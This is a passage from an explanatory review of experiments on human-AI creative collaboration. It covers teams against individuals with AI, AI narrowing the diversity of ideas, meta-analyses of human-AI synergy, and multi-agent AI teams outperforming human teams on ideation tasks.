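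The correlations are also too weak to explain much of the gain in ads. Among people with an AI partner, those whose share of task messages was ten percentage points higher made about 0.05 more ads. Having an AI partner raised that share by nine points, so even if the link were causal, it would account for only about 0.05 of the nearly two extra ads. Delegation was associated with better text but fewer ads, so it cannot explain why human-AI pairs made more ads. A simpler explanation is that the agent could write a whole text in one step and its partner could submit without anyone else's approval.

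The pattern reversed among pairs of people. Those who talked more about the task made fewer ads, while those who chatted more socially produced more. Rapport may help two strangers coordinate, but pairs may also have chatted more because the work was already going well.

### One chatbot was enough

In the Tsinghua experiment by Li and colleagues, teams with a chatbot for each member did no better on average than teams that shared one, though a team might gain from having several if AI worked like an extra colleague. The researchers treat this result as strong evidence that extra chatbots make no difference. But their estimate of the difference ranges from −0.30 to +0.17 points, and the overall effect of AI was only 0.42 points, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

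When each member had a chatbot, teams in which a few people wrote most of the prompts did better than teams that spread the prompting evenly. This fits the idea that AI helps a team through one person who uses it deeply, and that giving it to everyone else adds little. The extra chatbots did produce more very good work and more very poor work. A company that keeps only the best result could prefer that, for the reasons given in the best-draw calculation. Larger teams also gained more than smaller ones from having a chatbot for each member.

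Li and colleagues write in their abstract that one person with AI "matched the performance of conventional teams", but this holds only after they adjust for time spent. In the raw scores, people working alone with AI averaged 5.22, which was 0.38 points below teams without AI, and they turned in very poor work more often. The adjustment shrinks the gap to 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

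However, the average team had between three and four members. The size of the AI effect implies that teams' scores had a standard deviation of about one point. If the scores of individuals with AI varied as much, and someone picked the draft that the raters liked best out of three separate ones, that draft would average about 6.1, level with the teams that had AI. This estimate is rough because the researchers recruited the solo workers separately. Still, it suggests that three or four people working separately with AI might have done as well as a team of that size, although one person with AI did worse.

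### How much of a colleague AI replaced at P&G

*The Cybernetic Teammate* estimates how much of AI's benefit to individuals comes from replacing a colleague. AI raised the quality of individuals' proposals by 0.37 SD but that of teams' proposals by only 0.15 SD. Some of AI's help, such as drafting text, has nothing to do with collaboration and should benefit teams as much as individuals. On this reasoning, that help accounts for 0.15 of the 0.37 SD, or about 40%. The other 60% comes from AI providing what a colleague would contribute, which teams already had.

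The researchers call the split indicative because individuals and teams use AI in different ways. Two people who share a screen have to agree on what to ask the chatbot and what to do with its answer. If that makes them use it less well, AI's benefit to teams shrinks, and the calculation wrongly counts the shortfall as AI replacing a colleague. Chance is an even bigger problem, because the margin of error on AI's benefit to teams includes both zero, where all of the individual's gain would count as replacement, and 0.37 SD, where none of it would.

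The 60% is the share of AI's benefit that comes from replacing a colleague, not the share of a colleague's contribution that AI replaces. That share was larger, as more than nine-tenths of what a teammate added to average quality disappeared once people had AI. This is the best evidence for the view, but it too has a wide margin of error. Judging by the published standard errors, a teammate's true contribution on top of AI could be anywhere from −0.20 to +0.24 SD, and the top of that range equals what a teammate added without AI.

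The researchers also suggest that the first partner anyone gets, human or AI, may add a lot and the next one less. The third member of a team with AI would then add little, whether that was a person or the AI. Research on human teams has often found that each additional person contributes less and coordination becomes harder.

### Two people apart or together

The P&G experiment had no nominal group of two people working separately, but its results allow an estimate of how one would have done. Take the chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth, which matters most to a company looking for a hit. If one person's chance is *p*, the chance that at least one of two people working separately succeeds is

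$$1 - (1 - p)^2 .$$

For unaided individuals, *p* is 5.8%, so 1 − (1 − *p*)² is about 11%. For individuals with AI, *p* is 7.7%, which gives about 15%.

| Chance of at least one top-tenth proposal | One person | Two people working separately (calculated) | Two-person team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.8% | 11% | 9.5% |
| With AI | 7.7% | 15% | 15% |

Without AI, the separate workers do slightly better than the team, but with AI they tie. Two people each working alone with an AI system would therefore have, between them, about the same chance of an exceptional proposal as a team with AI. That chance, 15%, is the most quoted result in favour of teams with AI.

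The margins of error are wide because so few proposals reached the top tenth. With AI, the true gap between separate workers and a team could be about ten percentage points in either direction. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that teams with AI do better or worse per person than separate workers with AI.

The formula also assumes that the two people succeed or fail independently. That may not be true of people who use the same model, since proposals written with AI resembled each other more than those written without it. If the two people's successes had a correlation of 0.2, the 15% would fall to between 13% and 14%. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would fall to 7.7%, the same as for one person.

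The last assumption is that somebody recognizes the better proposal at no cost. A manager who picked one of the two at random would get an exceptional proposal 7.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for an unaided team. To match the unaided team, the manager would have to pick correctly more than 60% of the time when only one of the two proposals was exceptional. That is not especially demanding, but P&G's raters agreed with one another only weakly, and the students in the experiment by Girotra and colleagues judged their own ideas poorly.

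One person with AI scored almost as high on average as a team of two with AI, so picking at random between two people's separate proposals would work about as well as having them collaborate. A company could also give each person a different problem and get both solved at nearly the same quality, which is probably the better choice for routine work.

### What a team does besides writing the proposal

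Supporters of teams reply that a score for a written proposal leaves out much of what colleagues contribute, such as help in choosing between ideas. The P&G experiment itself offers evidence of this, since teams without AI were better than individuals with AI at picking their best idea. If each person works privately with a chatbot, nobody else sees the ideas they rejected or their reasons for the one they kept. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), a report on a small pilot, raises this worry about research teams, saying that private conversations with a model may break up the team's shared evaluation of its work. It argues for systems that connect what each researcher has done with AI and bring disagreements into the open, but presents this as an idea to test, not a finding of the pilot.

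Large companies can often make the choice elsewhere. P&G puts new ideas through a long process that discards most of them, and it could send both proposals through. Other people would then have to choose, and an employee who uses AI to produce more proposals would give them more to read.

A proposal also has to win support from the rest of the company. A marketer working alone with GPT-4 could write a proposal with a sensible technical side, but might struggle to answer an engineer who doubted that the product would work. A colleague from R&D who had helped write it could defend it, and would have some reason to want it built. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. It ended with the proposals, and the researchers could not observe which ones P&G went on to develop.

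Some evidence suggests that replacing a person on a team with AI can do harm that individual scores don't measure. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a laboratory study by Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) in which an AI system outperformed people at a task, but teams that included it did worse overall because members trusted each other less and coordinated badly. The study used an earlier kind of AI, and its findings apply more to replacing one member of a larger team than to putting one person in charge of a whole task.

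Two people who develop an idea together learn from each other, and both know afterwards why it took the form it did. Organizational researchers such as Linda Argote regard teams as the main place where companies learn and keep what they have learned. If a marketer asks a chatbot about formulation chemistry instead of asking a chemist, the proposal may be just as good, but the marketer may remember little of the answer and the chemist learns nothing about customers. The P&G researchers ask whether AI leads to real growth in knowledge across departments or only gives temporary access to it, but their participants spent one day on the task, which is too short to find out.

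## The view that people working together search more widely

Supporters of this view accept that AI often improves what one person produces, but they argue that it also makes everyone's results more alike, so the group as a whole explores less of the design space. If a company gives every employee the same chatbot in place of a colleague, twenty employees can draw only on their own experience and one model's suggestions, whereas twenty pairs could draw on the experience of forty people.

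There is strong evidence that AI makes results more alike, but much weaker evidence that people search more widely together than apart. Brainstorming research on nominal groups, in which people work separately and their ideas are then pooled, suggests that people search more widely apart.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Much of the later research builds on an experiment with short fiction. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups: 95 worked without AI, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Nearly nine in ten of the writers who could ask GPT-4 for ideas did so.

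Six hundred other people then rated the stories before learning which writers had AI. Stories by writers with access to one AI idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty than stories by unaided writers, and those by writers with access to five scored 8.1% higher. The gains went mainly to writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test, in which they had to name ten words as unrelated as possible, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

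To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser converted the stories into embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. They then scored, out of 100, how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. They note that the first increase was 10.7% of the 8.1-point range of scores in the unaided group. This comparison understates the effect, because a range depends on the two most extreme stories. If 95 scores follow a bell curve, their range is about five SDs, which would make both increases roughly half an SD.

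The writers received at most a few sentences of plot and wrote the stories themselves, so even fairly light use of AI made the stories more alike. Stories in both AI groups were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma because each writer does better by using AI, but readers get a narrower range of stories.

### Nine toys with the same name

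Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, found the same trade-off in data from Lee and Chung (2024) that had appeared to show only benefits from AI. Lee and Chung had randomly assigned people to think of gifts, toys or new uses for household items with ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), with a web search or with no help. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reproduced the main results from the original data, with ChatGPT raising creativity by 0.32 to 1.88 SD.

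Each person submitted one idea, so Meincke and colleagues could examine how much the whole pool varied. In one experiment, participants had to invent a toy that used a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people with ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from people without AI was unique.

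Across five experiments, ideas were significantly less diverse with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons. These comparisons measure the same ideas in several ways, so they amount to far fewer than 45 separate tests. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports the researchers' explanation that the task may have left little room for variety even without AI.

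### The pooled effect on diversity

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. About half of the comparisons used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The paper reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between group means in standard deviations, slightly corrected for small samples.

| Comparison | Pooled effect (g) | 95% margin | Number of comparisons |
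|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, people with AI against unaided people | +0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 21 |
| Creativity, AI alone against unaided people | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 | 100 |
| Diversity, people with AI against unaided people | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 | 6 |

They did not pool comparisons between people with AI and AI alone, so their results cannot show whether there is human-AI synergy. The middle row is also less certain than it looks, because a standard check suggested that some results favourable to AI were missing from the literature. Correcting for this put AI ahead by 0.36.

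An effect of −0.86 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical result produced with AI would be more similar to the others in its group than about 80% of unaided results are to the others in theirs. But the estimate comes from four studies with 1,017 people. Doshi and Hauser supplied two of the six comparisons, both using the same control group. Another study covered stories by 59 people and 60 language models and, judging by its title, compared people with models rather than people with and without AI. When Holzner and colleagues removed the most extreme result, the effect shrank to −0.66. It is fairly safe to conclude that AI reduces diversity, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

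The gain in creativity from AI also differed between groups. Laypeople improved by 0.65, while participants from universities or business showed no clear gain. A company of specialists might therefore lose variety without becoming much more creative, although the analysis includes no studies from after the first half of 2025.

### Why the same ideas recur

A language model learns from the writing of millions of people how likely each word is to follow the words before it, which gives it a single set of probabilities for the answers to any request. Developers then train it further on ratings combined across many people, which moves it towards answers that most people like. When it writes, it usually picks likelier words. Two strangers who ask for a new fitness product therefore draw from the same pool of answers, in which a few come up repeatedly. They may also type nearly the same request,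 which Meincke and colleagues suggest explains some of the overlap.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, contrast this with how knowledge is divided among people. In their example, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that plans routes around migration seasons, because birds make up a much larger share of a birdwatcher's knowledge than of the world's writing. They add a second cause, fixation, which also affects people. The model generates each new idea with its earlier ones as input, so if the first idea is a device that tracks progress, later ones tend to track progress too.

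Each person can have more ideas while the group as a whole has fewer, as an invented example shows. Four people each think of new uses for an empty jam jar. The AI usually suggests a candle holder, a herb pot, a pencil holder and a spice jar. People who use it keep all four suggestions and add one of their own.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener | herb pot, slug trap, seed store | the AI's four, slug trap |
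| Cook | spice jar, dressing shaker, biscuit cutter | the AI's four, biscuit cutter |
| Teacher | pencil holder, paint pot, insect viewer | the AI's four, insect viewer |
| Carpenter | screw store, candle holder, spice jar | the AI's four, screw store |
| Ideas per person | 3 | 5 |
| Different ideas in the group | 11 | 8 |

Everyone is better off, and the group has lost the seed store, the dressing shaker and the paint pot.

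In general, if one person has a chance *p<sub>i</sub>* of proposing idea *i*, then *n* people who each propose one idea can expect to come up with

$$\sum_i \left(1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right)$$

different ideas. Suppose that unaided people are equally likely to propose any of 100 ideas. Twenty of them would produce about 18 different ones. Now suppose that an AI gives the same answer half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 50 others. Twenty people who accept its suggestion would produce about 10.

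If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 18 ideas is on average about 0.28 SD better than the best of 10. That is almost exactly the pooled gain in average creativity from using AI, 0.27. In this example, a company that collected all twenty ideas and picked the best would therefore gain nothing from AI, even though the typical idea had improved.

### Two people, or one person and a chatbot

The experiments so far compare people who mostly worked alone, so they cannot show what a human partner adds. Lai, Luchini, Lauharatanahirun and Beaty tested this at Penn State in a preregistered experiment published in 2026. According to their preprint, *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, they randomly assigned 208 people to 68 human pairs or 72 human-AI pairs, with GPT-4o as the AI partner. The partners took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and writing a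 short story.

Beaty told McAuliffe (2026), in a Penn State *Q&A*, that human-AI pairs found about 12 uses per object, compared with about 10 for human pairs. The AI's ideas were also longer, at about 13 words to people's three. The human-AI pairs seemed more original until the researchers accounted for this difference in length. The adjustment is reasonable, since a wordy version of an ordinary idea can look more inventive than it is. But a longer description may also be a better-developed idea, in which case the adjustment removes some of what the AI contributed.

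The result for diversity is clearer. Ideas from human pairs differed more from one another than ideas from human-AI pairs, and the gap widened as the partners kept working. This was true even when the researchers looked only at each participant's own ideas, so the AI's long-winded style can't be the whole explanation. Lai suggests people may have been less engaged when their partner was a chatbot. Beaty thinks human partners bring in more of their own odd experiences.

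The widening gap may depend on how people used the chatbot. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) reports that people working with AI became more creative over many rounds only when the researchers instructed them to develop ideas jointly with it. An experiment by Min Tang and colleagues with 202 university students in Germany gives some independent support for the advantage of human partners. Pairs of students were more original than students who worked with ChatGPT or searched the web, according to PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*.

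None of this establishes that working together itself widens the search. The Penn State experiment had no nominal group, in which two people would have thought separately without having to take turns. Its human pairs also had twice as many people as its pairs with GPT-4o, and each person accounted for about five uses, compared with about 12 for each person working with GPT-4o.

Collaboration can narrow the search. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories through six steps, from a plan to a second revision, with a different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo at each step. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt. The all-human stories scored 0.53 and the all-AI stories 0.19, although raters found the AI stories more creative (5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale).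 But the diversity of the all-human stories fell by 0.11 between the first draft and the last, as more people worked on them. In one case, a reviser changed a draft that had strayed from the prompt so that it followed the prompt again. So people seem to search widely because they differ from each other, and passing work between them can reduce some of that difference.

### Whether the lost ideas were any good

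Losing variety would not matter if AI only removed bad ideas. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, using three kinds of writing that people did without AI: college admissions essays, lists of unusual uses for a brick or a knife, and advice to a student whose roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work. They collected GPT-5-mini's answers to the same prompts and scored how far each human answer was from the AI's usual clusters of ideas.

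They then compared these distances with nine measures of quality or achievement. Human answers further from the AI's did better on five and about equally well on the other four. Essays one SD further from the AI's scored 0.33 SD higher for creativity, and their authors had slightly higher college grades. Advice further from the AI's was more original but no better or worse overall.

Moon and colleagues compared human answers only with other human answers, so they did not show that ideas outside the AI's range are better than the AI's own. It is also not very surprising that ideas far from the common answers scored well on originality, since originality is a matter of being unusual. For a company looking for one excellent idea, though, losing these ideas matters even if they are only as good as the rest, because each one is another chance to find it.

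On content, P&G's results agree with those of the other experiments. Proposals written with AI resembled each other more, as did the advertisements in Ju and Aral's experiment. AI did not narrow the spread of quality among each P&G participant's five ideas, but this doesn't contradict this view, because five versions of the same refill pouch could have the same spread of scores as five unrelated products.

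Deng and colleagues raise a better objection about the measurements. Most of these studies rely on embeddings, which respond to wording as well as meaning. Two people's fitness ideas were both essentially to eat more fruit, but their similarity was only 0.37, where 1 means identical. Two AI ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71 because both had sensors, tracking and an app. Some would call those one idea applied to different equipment. Still, AI writes in a more uniform style than people do, so embeddings probably exaggerate how much variety it removes, though that would not explain why nine people gave their toys the same name.

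### Varied prompts, personas and several models

Meincke and Terwiesch advise companies to vary their prompts, start with people's own ideas and use several models. The evidence for using several models is discouraging. Moon and colleagues pooled lists of uses for a brick from 66 models and compared them with lists from 240 people. The people's ideas still lay much further from the common clusters, and those furthest from the models' ideas scored higher for originality. The models learn from much of the same text, and developers increasingly train new models on the output of older ones. However, every model answered the same plain request, so the study did not test several models with varied prompts.

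Changing the prompt seems to work better. In two experiments, Deng and colleagues had people and separate sessions of GPT-4o each propose ten fitness products, one at a time. They measured diversity by sorting the ideas into categories instead of using embeddings. Some sessions received a persona, an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. Some personas were modelled on famous innovators like Steve Jobs, whom writers often mention together. Others were modelled on randomly chosen ordinary people, such as a college student who loves Zumba, and were meant to make ideas differ more between sessions than the famous ones would. The ordinary personas did increase the differences between sessions, but each session then repeated its own themes more.

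To counter that repetition, Deng and colleagues told the model to list short titles, revise them to be more different, and then write out the ideas. With both techniques together, GPT-4o's ideas were more diverse than people's. The researchers repeated the experiments with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to check that the conclusions did not depend on one model. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, did not close the gap with people. Because the two techniques did close it, the narrowing is not built into the models. However, the experiments tested models working alone, and a person who receives ten unusual ideas may still choose the most familiar one.

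*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports an experiment with human writers, closely modelled on Doshi and Hauser's. The researchers used ten AI personas to generate 300 story plots and offered each writer either no plot, one, or up to five, drawn at random. They conclude that diverse personas can reduce the narrowing. But they analysed only 97 stories, about a third as many as Doshi and Hauser, which is too few to show whether diverse personas eliminate the narrowing or only reduce it.

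Putting a person at the right stage also helps. Li, Hu and colleagues ran more stories through their six steps, with people doing only one kind of step and GPT-4 Turbo doing the rest. When people wrote the plan, the final stories had a diversity of 0.36, about halfway between the all-AI and all-human stories, and raters found them about as creative as the all-AI ones. When people did the revising, diversity reached 0.40, but creativity was the lowest of the four arrangements at 4.54, though the drop was not statistically certain with about two dozen stories in each. When people only reviewed the drafts, diversity was 0.21, barely above the all-AI level, because the AI mostly ignored their comments. A person who wants to widen the search therefore has to contribute ideas and not just feedback.

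These remedies work only if someone applies them across many people. A writer who gets a good story from the standard prompt has no reason to ask for a stranger one. A company can give each team a different persona, or have everyone write down their own ideas before opening the chatbot, but no one can do that for a whole market or for all of science. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of over 41 million papers that links AI use in science to a narrower range of topics.

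## The view that AI alone does better than people using AI

Supporters of this view argue that most experiments leave out the strongest competitor, which is AI working alone. If a person with AI writes a better proposal than a person without it, the AI might have written an even better one on its own. The company would then be paying an employee to make the proposal worse. The Procter & Gamble experiment had no AI-only group, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* come from experiments that also tested the AI by itself.

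### Two standards for a person with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate two standards that are easy to confuse. Human augmentation means that a person with AI does better than a person alone. Human-AI synergy also requires beating the AI alone. If *H* is the average score of people alone, *A* the score of the AI alone and *C* the score of the two combined, then

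$$\text{augmentation} = C - H, \qquad \text{synergy} = C - \max(H, A).$$

The two can point in opposite directions, as these invented scores out of 10 show.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a new kettle for a catalogue | 5.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Plan the opening day of a village shop | 6.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

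An experiment on the kettle that left out AI alone would correctly report that AI raised the person's score by 1.5 points. But it would miss that the person using AI scored a point lower than AI alone, perhaps because the person cut the AI's best sentence. For the shop, the person knows the village and the AI suggests things the person forgot, so they do better together than either does alone.

The relevant standard depends on the choice someone faces. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital only needs to know whether AI helps the doctor. A company that can publish the AI's catalogue text unedited needs to know whether a person using AI does better than either would alone (synergy).

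### What the 2024 meta-analysis found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did 0.23 SD worse than the better of the two alone (95% CI 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 SD better than people alone. Some writers therefore cite the paper as evidence that people with AI usually do better, and others as evidence that they usually do worse. Both are right, because they use different baselines. The gain over people alone is probably somewhat overestimated, because the researchers found signs that experiments showing such a gain were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two alone.

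On tasks that required choosing from fixed options, such as judging whether a review was fake, people using AI did 0.27 SD worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. On tasks that required creating something, they did 0.19 SD better. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks is not. Its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to +0.48, and only 34 comparisons, about a tenth of the total, involved creating anything. The paper therefore only weakly supports the common claim that in creative work, people and AI do better together than either does alone.

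Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. Adding the AI raised people's performance by 0.46 SD where people were better, while adding a person lowered the AI's performance by 0.54 SD where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier experiment. Both tasks used the same screen layout and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

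In nearly all of these experiments, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so the person could only help by overruling the AI when it was wrong. For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed about four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but for every 100 birds, they corrected about 17 more answers than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

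If this explanation is right, better AI makes synergy harder to reach, because the AI outperforms people on more tasks. But the standard is also demanding because it assumes that a manager knows beforehand whether the person or the AI is better at the task. A manager who chose between them by coin toss would average 64% accuracy on the reviews and 77% on the birds, less than the combination achieved on either task. Averages can also hide the most serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions, a lower average score may be acceptable if a person prevents a few disastrous mistakes.

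### The same pattern with newer AI

Most of the AI in that meta-analysis was older software that sorts or predicts. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and shares almost no experiments with the earlier paper. The results are similar. People with AI did 0.35 SD worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, with a margin of 0.18 to 0.52. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to 0.20 SD.

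This does not prove that the loss has grown since 2023, because the two papers' margins of error overlap and their tasks differ. The evidence also comes from only 54 experiments, all in peer-reviewed publications, which usually appear long after the release of the models they tested. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, although a second AI system reviewed another 30 and found no wrong averages or sample sizes.

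Synergy was more likely in experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task than in those where both worked on all of it. The 2024 paper found a difference in the same direction, but only three of its 106 experiments had divided the work in advance. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so this correlation is a reason to test dividing the work, not proof that it helps.

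People using AI can do better than AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves, and people with GPT-4o did better than either people or GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI got wrong alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. The paper attributes this to skill in getting useful information from the AI and checking it for errors. Working with a person also greatly narrowed the gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. People apparently made up for much of what the weaker model lacked, so it is unclear how much they could add to a model much stronger than GPT-4o.

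### What a human crowd added

All these averages mix many kinds of task. For inventing products and businesses, the earliest large comparison was *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2023), which ran an online contest between January and May 2023 for business ideas that reduce waste by reusing materials. Each entrant received $10, and the winner received $1,000. Of 310 entries, 125 were complete and on topic. GPT-4 was then given the same problem. In the evaluation, 300 Americans with some interest in the subject each rated 13 ideas from a random sample of 54 of the crowd's ideas and 180 of GPT-4's.

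On average, GPT-4's ideas scored higher than the crowd's for environmental and financial value (3.52 against 3.35) but lower for novelty (3.39 against 3.51), though the novelty gap is clear only in an analysis that counts all 3,900 ratings separately. Novelty scores differed more in their spread, with a standard deviation of 0.51 for the crowd and 0.37 for GPT-4. The crowd's ideas were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to receive the highest novelty rating.

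By the best-draw calculation, a wider spread of scores can outweigh a much larger number of ideas. GPT-4 produced 730 ideas, almost six times as many as the crowd's 125. If the scores follow a bell curve, the most novel crowd idea would score about 4.8 and the most novel GPT-4 idea about 4.6, while the most valuable idea from each source would score about 4.2. These figures are rough because disagreement among raters inflates the spread of both sets. GPT-4 seems to have needed all its extra ideas to match the crowd's best on value, and to have still fallen short on novelty.

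A small change to the instructions narrowed the novelty gap. For half of the GPT-4 ideas that people rated, the researchers kept one conversation going and told the model to make each idea different from the previous ones. These ideas averaged 3.47 for novelty, compared with 3.30 for ideas from separate conversations and 3.51 for the crowd's ideas, and the remaining difference from the crowd could be chance. They were just as valuable as the ideas from separate conversations, but still 5.9 percentage points less likely than the crowd's to receive the top novelty rating.

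The 2023 paper calls GPT-4's entries "AI solutions". The published version, *The Crowdless Future?* (2024), calls them "human-AI solutions" because people designed the prompts. But people did not develop the ideas with GPT-4. A script collected its answers, which took about 27 seconds each. Most people would call this AI working alone, so the experiment compares AI with a crowd. It cannot show whether people who worked on the ideas with GPT-4 would have done better than either AI alone or the crowd.

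Entrepreneur magazine reports that the crowd's 125 ideas took 2,520 hours of work and cost $2,555, while GPT-4's 730 took 5.5 hours and cost $27.01. The raters earned about $18 each on average, or roughly $5,500 in total. That is about $24 for every idea they rated, compared with less than four cents to generate an idea with GPT-4. Anyone who uses AI alone to explore a design space still has to find the good ideas among hundreds, and in this experiment people did that work.

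### Two AI agents against two people

In the 2023 contest, GPT-4 never revised its ideas. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* that such tests underestimate AI, because people normally improve an idea by discussing it. They had two GPT-4 agents work on three problems: how to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, what to do about disruptive employee parties, and how society could save water. Each answer had to be 50 to 100 words.

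In one arrangement, an agent proposed an idea and another scored its creativity from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. They repeated this until the score reached 10, usually after about four rounds. In another, both agents criticized and rewrote the idea in turn. The researchers compared these arrangements with a single GPT-4 agent that answered once, and with 102 pairs of people who had solved the same problems in an online chatroom in December 2023. The people came from a UK university's pool of research volunteers, and most had a degree. Three trained people then rated all 1,212 answers.

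| Creativity compared with human pairs | Cafeteria | Parties | Saving water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI agents, different roles | higher | higher | higher |
| Two AI agents, same role | higher | higher | higher |
| One AI agent | higher | higher | no clear difference |

Novelty followed the same pattern, but usefulness was less consistent. On the party problem, only the single agent's answers were more useful than those of the human pairs. On saving water, where the single agent had lost its advantage in creativity, all three AI arrangements gave more useful answers than people did, and the agents with different roles did best.

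Luan and colleagues attribute the AI pairs' success to the exchange between agents. Revision could also explain it, since the pairs rewrote their answers several times and the single agent never did. One agent that criticized and rewrote its own work four times might have done just as well. The experiment also didn't test people working separately or a person working with AI, so it shows that AI pairs can beat human pairs but not that adding a person would have made the AI worse.

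### Larger teams of AI agents

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, included more models and more ways of working. They recruited 462 people, mostly students or graduates, through university and college mailing lists and a Cambridge volunteer pool, and formed 74 teams of three and 40 teams of six. Each team worked on three of six problems, with up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea for each. Some problems were familiar, such as plastic waste and staff turnover. Others were strange, such as a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry", so that a model could not have memorized an answer.

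The AI teams also had three or six members. Some teams were made up of copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and some of copies of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering. Others mixed models from different companies. The researchers kept 4,541 ideas from these teams. Five trained people rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. The researchers rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

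AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.5 SD, which is several times larger than most effects in this field. Nearly all of the difference came from novelty, where AI teams scored 0.53 and human teams 0.31. The two groups' ideas were about equally useful.

Most of this advantage did not come from teamwork among the agents. A single agent already scored between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model. To find out what discussion adds, the researchers compared five arrangements. In one, the agents proposed and rated ideas but never discussed them. In the others they

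- brainstormed freely, and one of them summarized the result;
- took turns to accept, change or replace ideas from a shared list;
- proposed one new idea at a time and compared it with the existing ones (iterative refinement);
- aimed for novelty while working separately, then revised the ideas together to make them more useful.

| Average creativity score | One agent | Team, no discussion | Team, iterative refinement |
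|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.253 | 0.212 | 0.308 |
| o3, set to reason at length | 0.306 | 0.322 | 0.343 |

For GPT-4.1, a team that did not discuss its ideas did worse than one agent, and iterative refinement helped the most. The o3 teams scored about the same however they worked. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning at length already gives a model the benefits that a weaker one gets from discussion. If so, AI-only teams may matter less as models improve. The gain from teamwork is also smaller than it looks, because the researchers compared each model's single agent with its best team arrangement, and the best of several arrangements usually scores well partly by luck.

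Neither people nor AI did better in larger teams. Human teams scored 0.142 with six members and 0.155 with three, while GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.271 with six and 0.280 with three. Neither difference between team sizes is statistically clear. Giving GPT-4.1 agents different personalities, based on descriptions of real participants, made their ideas more useful and less novel but no more creative overall.

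The human teams were at a disadvantage because they talked in real time and so suffered the process loss that people working separately avoid, but this probably doesn't explain why AI did better. The standard deviation of the human scores was about 0.09. If people working separately matched the teams' average score, and someone always picked the best idea, three people would reach about 0.23 and six about 0.27, both below the average AI team. Comparing the single best ideas, 0.77 for AI and 0.48 for people, is less fair because the AI teams had 13 times as many attempts. The top 5% of each group is a better comparison, and AI led there by 0.53 to 0.37.

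Hu and colleagues also used embeddings to trace how each conversation moved between topics. Both people and AI had more creative ideas when their conversations ranged widely. This links creativity to exploration within a team, but provides little evidence about collective diversity.

### Short answers and polished prose

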